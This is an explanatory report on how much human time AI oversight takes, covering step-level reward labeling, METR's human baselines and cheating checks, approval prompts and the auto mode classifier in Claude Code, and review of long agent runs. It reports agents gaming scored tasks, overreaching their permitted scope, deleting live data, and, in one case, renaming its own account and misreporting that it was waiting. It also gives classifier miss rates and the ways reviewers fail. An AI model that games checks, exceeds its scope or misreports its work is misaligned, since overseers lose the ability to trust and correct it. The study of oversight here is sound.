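Software could check the final answers, but people had to read solutions written by a version of GPT-4 and mark each step as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, or roughly 11 per solution. Assuming ten seconds per label, the work would have taken about 2,200 hours.

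Lightman and colleagues tested the reward models by having each one choose the best of many solutions to new problems. The model trained on step labels chose a correct solution for 78.2 percent of problems from a standard mathematics test, more than the model trained on final answers did. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the model trained on step labels was right 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the model trained on final answers.

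These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a fairer comparison on a smaller scale. They used the large step-trained model in place of human labelers and trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions. Step grading worked better than outcome grading at every dataset size. Part of the difference came from solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which the automatic check marked as correct. But step grading also did better than outcome labels from the large model, which could identify many of those solutions as wrong.

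An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar final performance on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, a more capable model and many more human labels. The advantage of step grading may therefore depend on how difficult the work is.

They also reduced the number of labels needed by showing people solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The reward model had to be wrong about at least one step in each solution, so a person's labels were likely to improve it. In the smaller experiments, this made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random. If the same ratio held for people, 800,000 labels chosen this way would be as useful as about 2.1 million random ones. But the method needs an answer key to find the wrong solutions, and tasks such as writing a business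 plan don't have one.

### How each method grows with task length

Step grading uses more labels, but it doesn't always take much more human time. Without an answer key, a person checking a solution has to read until they find a mistake or reach the end, and by then they have done most of the work of labeling the steps. Lightman and colleagues used labels only up to the first mistake, partly to keep the human effort similar for the two methods.

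Stopping at the first mistake saves the most time when the system is unreliable. If a solution has n steps and each has an independent probability e of being wrong, the average number of steps a person reads is

L = (1 − (1 − e)ⁿ) / e

For two assumed error rates, this gives:

| Chance of a mistake at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 95 | 632 |

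A person grading the less reliable system reads at most about 20 steps on average, however long the task. With the more reliable system, they read most of the work. Each step may also take longer to judge in a long task, because the person has to remember more earlier steps.

If software can check the result, outcome grading needs no human labels, however long the task is. But a failing grade gives less guidance as the task gets longer. The mistake could be in any of 10 steps in a short solution or any of 1,000 in a long one, so longer tasks take more training attempts to identify the faulty steps.

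Errors in step grading also accumulate. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. If the reward model gives every step a 99 percent probability, a 20-step solution scores 82 percent and a 200-step solution scores 13 percent. A small tendency to underrate correct steps would therefore lower the scores of long solutions much more than those of short ones.

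A correct step can be hard to define for an agent. An agent that looks for a file in the wrong folder may still be searching sensibly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers have to estimate the value of such actions from how the task turns out.

### What tests and proofs leave to people

Researchers soon looked for ways to avoid labeling steps by hand. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) called expert annotation difficult to scale. Later work generated the labels automatically, and some recent projects use formal verification software, which checks reasoning against strict logical rules.

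People still have to make sure that automatic tests measure the right thing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses software tasks that a computer can score. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could earn a high score without doing the intended work.

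People also check the scores afterwards. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluating one AI system takes about 1,000 runs. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the system may have cheated, and staff look for more by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores. The full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

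*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes using simple programs to check individual steps. Each operation has declared input and output types, and software confirms that the data match them. This avoids the need for people to label steps or for a learned judge that a system could fool. Such a check can confirm that an operation returned a date, but usually not that the date is correct.

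Computer-checked proofs leave much less room for error. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes a mathematical statement in a formal language, and the software verifies that every step of the proof follows from accepted rules. Even if the proof is thousands of lines long, a person only has to read the statement and its definitions to make sure they express the intended claim.

Checking that a Lean statement expresses the intended claim can take expert knowledge. Lean's ordinary subtraction for natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something different in Lean, and the software will accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. If the statement's assumptions contradict each other, it will accept a proof of any conclusion.

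The human time needed depends on how long and difficult the statement is, and even a very long proof may have a statement of only a page. Statements about software are often longer because they have to list everything the program must do. A proof that a payment program never loses money doesn't show that it pays the right person, unless the statement includes that requirement.

### How often model graders agree with people

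Most professional work can't be graded by a test or a proof, so developers use language models instead. Three projects compared a model's grades with grades from people:

| Work graded | Agreement with people | Size of the human check |
|---|---|---|
| Professional work in GDPval | 66% | Expert comparisons on the public tasks |
| Yes-or-no questions in PaperBench | 83% | Five partial replications |
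| Steps of a question-answering system | 84% | 50 sequences of steps |

The last row comes from *PRO-Step* (2026), which trained a system that searches for documents before answering a question. A language model wrote the step labels, and the research team checked a sample of 50 sequences by hand. With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could easily be several points higher or lower.

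These percentages don't show which grader is best, because some work is much harder to judge. GDPval's experts agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time, so 66 percent was close to the best a grader could be expected to achieve. When OpenAI asked other experts to reconsider work by GPT-5 that had lost a comparison, they rated GPT-5's version better about 23 percent of the time.

Such disagreement matters less when a developer wants an average. Hundreds of comparisons can show which of two models does better work even if many individual verdicts are doubtful. A client who needs to know whether one report is safe to use has much less evidence. More expert readers would help, but each would need another hour or two.

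The PaperBench judge would make about 70 mistakes on a rubric with 416 questions. Some would cancel out in the final grade if the judge didn't consistently favor one kind of answer. A more expensive judge based on o1 was only slightly more accurate and cost $830 per attempt. Starace and colleagues expected judges to improve, but they hadn't tested theirs on work designed to fool it.

A grader can also agree with the experts at a high rate and still fail on the cases that matter most. About 3 percent of GPT-5's losing work was catastrophic, or at most 2 percent of everything it produced. A grader that missed every catastrophic case would therefore lose at most two percentage points of agreement.

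Patwardhan and colleagues recommended that people keep using expert graders for GDPval and said their model grader wasn't a full substitute. Model graders have still made the test usable without a large team of experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (October 2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge throughout its main analysis. The judge had a rubric for each task, which the system doing the work didn't see. In a separate check, three model judges agreed with each other on 72 to 77 percent of comparisons, slightly more than the experts did. But models can agree because they make the same mistakes, and the check doesn't show how often any of the three would agree with an expert.

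### Timing people on long tasks

METR also pays people to do the tasks themselves. It measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, so it needs to know how long each one takes a skilled person. These measured times are called human baselines.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used baselines from professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people. One task, described by the newsletter Understanding AI, took people about eight hours and involved writing custom code for a graphics chip to handle trade executions while preserving everything the original program did.

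Of about 460 attempts at these longer tasks, METR used 286 successful ones. It left out the rest because the person failed, used forbidden AI tools, or worked on a task outside the selected set. Including 249 attempts at much shorter tasks, the project used 2,529 hours of recorded human work.

METR can use the same human baseline for every AI system it tests, but a task stops being useful once nearly every new system can do it. By January 2026, METR had 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours. It had measured human times for only five of them, and the other times were estimates. METR said in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it needed to build much longer tasks, and in May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

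*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a METR researcher, calculates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work, more than METR's entire original set of baselines took. The work could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting task design or failed attempts.

More money can't remove all of the delay. METR defines a long task as one that people can't easily split into independent parts, so hiring four people doesn't reduce a 32-hour baseline to eight hours. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* quotes a reply in which METR staff described building a new set of tasks with the research group Epoch. AI systems seem to have solved some of those tasks before the set was finished.

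Estimating the human times is much cheaper than measuring them, but the results are less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to see how much errors in the human times would matter. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would make an AI system's measured ability 2.3 times too high or too low. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the measurements by 28 to 47 percent. The estimated rate of progress changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so rough baselines may be enough to show a trend, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a system has crossed a particular threshold.

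Developers have sometimes asked experts for an overall opinion instead. Claude Opus 4.6 scored too high for Anthropic's tests to rule out a higher risk level, so the company asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and they said it couldn't. A survey like this takes very little time, but outsiders have reason to be wary of a company's opinion of its own product.

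Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November that AI capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR's update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also included open-ended work that depends on judgment. In one task, AI systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, they designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Experts would have to review each new system's test designs, whereas a human baseline can be reused.

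## Approving a coding agent's actions one by one

Deciding whether a coding agent may run one command takes a few seconds, while grading a finished report can take an expert an hour, but the agent may ask hundreds of times a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). A developer who kept this setting couldn't give the agent a large task and walk away, because it stopped and waited for each answer.

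To answer an approval prompt well, a person must work out what the command will do on this particular computer and whether the task calls for it. Deleting a folder may be routine if it holds temporary files, but disastrous if it holds the only copy of a customer's data. Reviewing the finished code may not reveal the mistake, because an agent can delete data or expose secrets without leaving any trace in the code it delivers (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

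Anthropic estimates that approval prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions every day. Answering 100 prompts takes about 8 minutes at 5 seconds each, or 50 minutes at 30 seconds each. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured the time in a simulation with people from outside the software industry. They took an average of 142 seconds to answer 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each, although these prompts described each action in plain language.

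Those totals don't account for how disruptive the interruptions are. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something," which defeated the purpose of using a fast tool.

### How developers answer

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93 percent. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast between prompts and plans as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

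The approval rate is weak evidence by itself. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 percent of commands. The comparison with plans is also limited as evidence, because a plan contains many things to object to. If a plan has 16 steps and a developer independently objects to each step 3 percent of the time, they will reject 39 percent of plans without examining any step more closely than they would a command. Users can also interrupt the agent after approving a command. In the sessions covered by *SWE-chat* (2026), they interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns.

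Developers' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reported that 5 percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules nearly as broad. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost all permission prompts. The review share was zero for commands covered by these settings.

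Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be more careful when approving its actions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61 percent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not significantly lower than the 67 percent among the other developers.

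Seventy percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

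Salerno and colleagues got somewhat better results from 107 software practitioners. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. But 77 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do so in practice, the most dangerous requests should get the most attention.

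### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers refused only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Approving a planted command did no harm, because the software had changed only the text of the prompt.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the developer's place. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 percent.

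Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 (5 percent) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, barely more than auto mode alone. Adding a person who answers prompts in this way would therefore use a lot of human time for very little extra protection.

With more than a thousand testers, chance could move the 13.6 percent figure by only about two percentage points. It's much less certain that the figure applies to ordinary work, because Anthropic had a product to promote and the testers weren't working on their own code. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether a few people were consistently careful or whether people become more careful after a first scare.

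People did much better in Yan's simulation, which was independent of any vendor. Participants supervised an assistant that handled email, travel and purchases for a day, and 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these unrequested actions. They were more lenient when an action seemed helpful. About 88 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 percent let it post publicly that the user was traveling.

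Several differences could explain the gap between 13.6 and 59.6 percent. Yan's test used plain language and lasted a few minutes, and more than a third of its prompts should have been refused, whereas a developer might see hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one. Neither experiment involved real consequences, so developers working on systems they care about could catch a higher share than participants did in Anthropic's test.

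The 89 percent figure for auto mode should be read with similar caution, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. An agent's own mistakes are often less obvious. In an earlier test, Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which its agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

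In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The collection can't show whether people would have done better, because it includes some actions that employees had already caught and refused.

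Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. When it made auto mode the default, Anthropic still advised developers to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers use).

### Why people stop looking

People get worse at detecting rare problems as a monitoring session goes on. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this the vigilance decrement. The classic case is a radar operator who must constantly watch a nearly empty screen for a faint signal that rarely appears.

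Automation complacency can affect people who aren't tired. Someone who supervises a machine that is usually right comes to rely on it and checks it less. In research cited by Wu and colleagues, people monitored automation less closely when they were busy with something else, as a developer is when working on another task while an agent runs.

People also pay less attention to security warnings after repeated exposure, an effect called habituation, according to studies cited by Salerno and colleagues. Approval prompts look much the same for harmless and dangerous commands, so a developer who has approved hundreds of harmless ones can approve a dangerous one out of habit.

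Anthropic's testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The vigilance decrement could explain this fall, but so could habituation. Some of the fall might also come from differences between people, if those who clicked fastest were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands early on, too soon for tiredness to be the cause. Complacency is a plausible reason, but some testers may not have understood the commands or cared what happened to a test environment. A break would at best have restored their early catch rate of about 17 percent.

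There is also a practical reason to stop reading. The human time needed to stop one dangerous command is

H = t / (d × c)

where t is the time per prompt, d is the fraction of prompts that are dangerous, and c is the catch rate. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is dangerous. A developer who reads each prompt for 30 seconds and never misses a danger will spend 8.3 hours for each dangerous command they stop. Most people won't read harmless commands for a full working day to find one bad one.

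But clicking through quickly is no more efficient than careful reading. At 5 seconds per prompt and a catch rate of 13.6 percent, stopping one dangerous command takes 10.2 hours. If the catch rate falls to 5 percent, it takes almost 28 hours. The developer spends little time on each prompt but misses so many dangerous commands that stopping one takes more total time than it would with careful reading.

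### When more prompts can lower safety

In Turan's simulation, described earlier, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action at the ℓth request is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before fatigue sets in. An automatic filter gives each of 125 actions a risk score and sends those above some threshold to the reviewer. A high threshold lets dangerous actions through without review, while a low one tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous actions. Turan looked for the threshold that let the fewest through in total:

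| Requests before fatigue (C) | Share of actions sent at the best threshold | Dangerous actions let through at that threshold | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At each capacity, the reviewer did better when the filter held back at least a quarter of the actions. The best share to hold back was higher for the reviewer with the most stamina, so a setting that suits one person might overload another.

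The benefit of sending the reviewer fewer actions depends on which ones the filter holds back. In this model, even an exhausted reviewer stops one dangerous action in five, but nobody stops a dangerous action that skips review. If the filter held back actions at random, the reviewer would stop fewer dangerous ones on average, and sending everything would still be the best policy. Sending less helps only if the filter removes mostly harmless actions, so that more of the dangerous ones arrive before the reviewer tires.

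No people took part in these simulations, and Turan proposes a study to fit the fatigue curve to real reviewers. All the experiments used the same 125 actions. Turan chose them to be difficult and was the only person who labeled them.

Yan's experiment tested this idea on a small scale with real people. In one group, a model automatically allowed 8 of the 18 actions and asked the person about the other 10, which included all 7 cases of overreach. This group blocked 53.9 percent of the overreach, compared with 59.6 percent for people who answered all 18 prompts, so nearly halving the number of prompts brought no improvement. But a few minutes of work may not tire anyone, and in Turan's model a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would also do equally well with 10 prompts or 18.

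If real reviewers initially perform like Anthropic's testers rather than Turan's simulated reviewer, they would approve most dangerous commands even on a schedule that kept them all fresh.

### What replaced the prompts

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026. The company began making it the default for individual and team subscribers in August, and by November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions under Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start with manual approval.

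In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its project folder without a check, because developers can inspect and undo most such edits later. Most other actions go to the classifier. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version in which the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't persuade it to approve an action.

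The classifier worked in two stages. A quick check blocked anything doubtful, and a slower check then reconsidered those blocks. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions. Adding the slower check cut this to 0.4 percent but raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer false alarms. A tired developer makes a similar tradeoff but catches a much smaller share of overreaching actions.

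Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, developers choose which mode to use. An engineer interviewed in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) switches from auto mode to manual approval when the agent works on production infrastructure. If many developers do this, manual sessions contain riskier work, and the comparison makes manual review look worse than it is.

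Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that asking people to approve every action doesn't work, but pointed out that auto mode had missed 11 percent of the planted commands. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This isolation removes the need for many prompts, but someone has to set it up and adjust it whenever the agent needs something new.

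An independent test found auto mode much weaker when users hadn't said exactly what the agent could touch. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents deliberately ambiguous maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files without saying whose. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope and blocked 19 of 52 that were within it. The checks in OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code missed even more of the out-of-scope actions.

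For most of these actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had found. When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope and repeated the checks, Claude Code's misses fell from 67 to 8 percent and its false alarms fell from 42 to 2 percent. (The 67 percent comes from a second run on the same actions, and verdicts vary between runs.) The three agents also stopped proposing actions outside the permitted scope when they redid the maintenance tasks with the scope stated.

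Spending a minute on such a sentence takes as long as answering 12 prompts at 5 seconds each, and the sentence could cover the whole task. But Yang and colleagues wrote their sentences from an answer key, so they left nothing out. Users have to anticipate what might go wrong, and Yan found that they often avoid deciding in advance. When 35 people set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that these rules sent back to them, and blocked less overreach overall than people who were asked about every action. They also didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing the rules was counted.

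Auto mode pauses, and the agent resumes asking a person for approval, when the classifier blocks an action three times in a row or 20 times in a session, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. Approving the action that triggered the prompt turns auto mode back on. The agent normally responds to a single block by trying a safer approach, so most blocks take no human time. At the earlier false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session would reach 20 mistaken blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions.

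These prompts should be easier to take seriously, because they are rare and appear only after something has gone wrong or confused the classifier. But by then the developer may not have followed the work for a long time, and Anthropic's experiment measured only people who were answering prompts throughout. In runs where nobody is available to answer, the blocked action doesn't go ahead and the agent continues with the rest of its task.

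Developers can also require a prompt for particular commands. An engineering manager quoted by Vorwerck has set auto mode not to approve any action that sends a message to another person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft similarly argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Two-thirds of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

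Reviewing only these changes doesn't necessarily save time, but it lets a developer spend much longer on each one. Someone who spends ten minutes on each of five production changes a day uses 50 minutes, the same as someone who reads 100 prompts a day for 30 seconds each.

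## Reviewing what agents did on long runs

A developer who stops approving individual actions can still oversee the whole run by watching and interrupting it, answering the agent's questions, or checking the finished work. These jobs come up less often than approval prompts but require far more reading. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts, and each prompt led to an average of 10 actions and 2,400 words of output. At 250 words per minute, the output from one prompt would take almost ten minutes to read, and the output from the whole session would take about 38.

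Users who know a subject well are best able to judge an agent's work, but they have even more of it to read. A prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice.

### How often people step in

In a February 2026 study of agents, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn, which ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat from mid-January. The rise was steady across model releases, so Anthropic thinks it partly reflects users trusting the agent more or giving it harder tasks.

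Anthropic's own employees intervened less over a similar period, from an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. The agent may have made fewer mistakes, or the employees may have paid less attention. The success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled over the same months, which favors the first explanation, although Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

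Among Claude Code's users in general, by contrast, interruptions became more frequent with experience. People with around 10 sessions' experience interrupted 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. Experienced users also let the agent run without any manual approval more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20 percent of the time, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to more than 40 percent.

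Anthropic plausibly concludes that experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary instead of approving each action. But there are other reasons for their higher interruption rate. Someone who approves every action can reject a bad one when the agent asks for approval, so they need to interrupt less. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of them. In another 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the same mix applies to experienced users, they correct the agent or give it missing information in about 3 percent of turns.

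On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than users interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), while only 11 percent of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Stopping to ask saves people from watching for the moment when the agent needs them, but only if the agent recognizes that moment. The theories of asking for help are limited by the same assumption.

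Anthropic also looked at tool calls by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement. At least 33 percent of calls on highly complex tasks therefore had no person involved, even though an early mistake in a complex task can affect more later steps.

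A 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, found that agents in commercial use tend to be simple and supervised by people. Very long runs may still be unusual outside software, where people can test and review the results before release. Anthropic expects people in law, medicine and finance to be slower to let agents work alone, because checking the work there may take as much expertise as doing it.

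### More output than anyone can read

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents that the company's employees had started themselves were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the company's research organization, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026).

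Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words per minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
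| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through about 9 percent of the output and have no time left to act on it.

Much of that text, such as drafts that the agent later replaces, probably doesn't need a reader. But reading even 30 percent of an engineer's weekly agent output would take 127 hours, far more than a work week. That is about the share that clinicians had to review for Sonnet 5 in the test by Chatrath and colleagues.

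Employees have responded by spending more time on what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, managing agents instead of doing the task directly. It includes writing specifications for runs with several agents, building tools that show what agents are doing, and having one agent review another's output. Meta-work grew from 10 to 22 percent of employees' work and was highest in infrastructure, at 29 percent. An infrastructure engineer who spent all of that time reading would still read less than 3 percent of their agents' output, assuming those agents wrote as much as the average in engineering and research.

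Agents also compete for people's attention. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help as urgently for a juice box they can't open as for a bleeding finger. Hochstein says this happens because agents lack a good model of what the engineer is doing, so they can't tell when a request is worth an interruption. Some employees have built an agent to sort the other agents' requests, which reduces interruptions but adds another system whose mistakes someone has to notice.

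*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that about 80 percent of the time in interactive sessions passed while the agent waited for a person. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) instead gives 80 percent as the share of delays that came from waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck, but Hochstein points out that they don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs very little compared with an idle employee, and an engineer who leaves five sessions waiting while thinking carefully about a sixth may be using their time well.

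So far, the limited reading doesn't seem to have raised the share of code that engineers throw away. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code at the same rate as human-written code. They acknowledged that engineers didn't adopt agents at random. The comparison also counts only code that someone chose to remove, so it leaves out mistakes that nobody has found. Code contributions per engineer had risen to 5.1 times their December 2025 level, so at an unchanged rate people would be reversing about five times as many.

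The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much supervision remains. Reported figures for Anthropic's code range from 80 percent (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) to more than 90 percent (The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*). Code would count as written by Claude whether an engineer specified every detail of the program or gave a one-line instruction and accepted whatever came back.

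A better measure is who makes the decisions. In the 400,000 sessions that Anthropic studied, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. This saves users a lot of time, but they learn about most of the execution decisions afterwards, if at all. Users' share of the planning decisions may fall too. In an internal experiment described by The Next Web, Claude's choice of next step at difficult points in research sessions matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026.

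### What developers check instead

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents for professional work, most of them several times a week. The developers oversaw agents in four ways: setting limits before giving the agent a task, working out a plan with it, watching it run, and reviewing what it had done. Research on oversight had mostly studied watching and reviewing. A count of hours spent reviewing finished code leaves out the rest of this work.

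The developers wanted efficient oversight and accepted that it wouldn't be perfect. They found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Others read an agent's plan instead of checking each step, because they assumed the agent would follow it. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all were fairly experienced with agents. The interviews can show that skilled people use these shortcuts, but not how common the shortcuts are or how many defects get through.

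Reading the plan seems a sensible use of limited time because serious errors often start early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the first serious error in 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In half of the runs, the error occurred within the first 18 percent of the steps. The visible failure typically came about two-thirds of the run later, so a developer who looks only at the end may miss the cause.

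Wang and colleagues describe an agent working in a simulated software company. Its task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then download the code and start a server. The agent, logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A developer could reasonably have approved the plan to ask Alex, but on returning 22 minutes later would have found no server and might not have noticed the renamed account.

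Logs often contain enough evidence to catch such errors. In 72 percent of the failed runs, something in the log contradicted the agents' mistaken belief before the run failed. No agent acted on that evidence in 88 percent of those cases, or about 60 of the 95 failed runs. A person who read the whole log might have noticed it, but reading a log takes time. Wang and colleagues left out logs longer than 200,000 characters because, in their view, neither a person nor a model reads that much in one pass. At six characters per word, a log of that length has about 33,000 words and would take more than two hours to read.

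A language model did the tracing for this study, and it rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of its 96 records. The study also covered only failed runs. Successful runs may contain many ignored contradictions that didn't matter. If so, a reviewer who investigated each one would waste a lot of time.

The final answer can be misleading for reasons unrelated to the agent's reasoning. In 26 of 58 failed runs from one collection, a content filter shut down the agent in charge, and the surrounding software produced a final answer that no agent had written. Someone who read only the answer would have had no reason to suspect this. Wang and colleagues found these cases with a simple text search, which takes almost no human time once someone knows what to search for.

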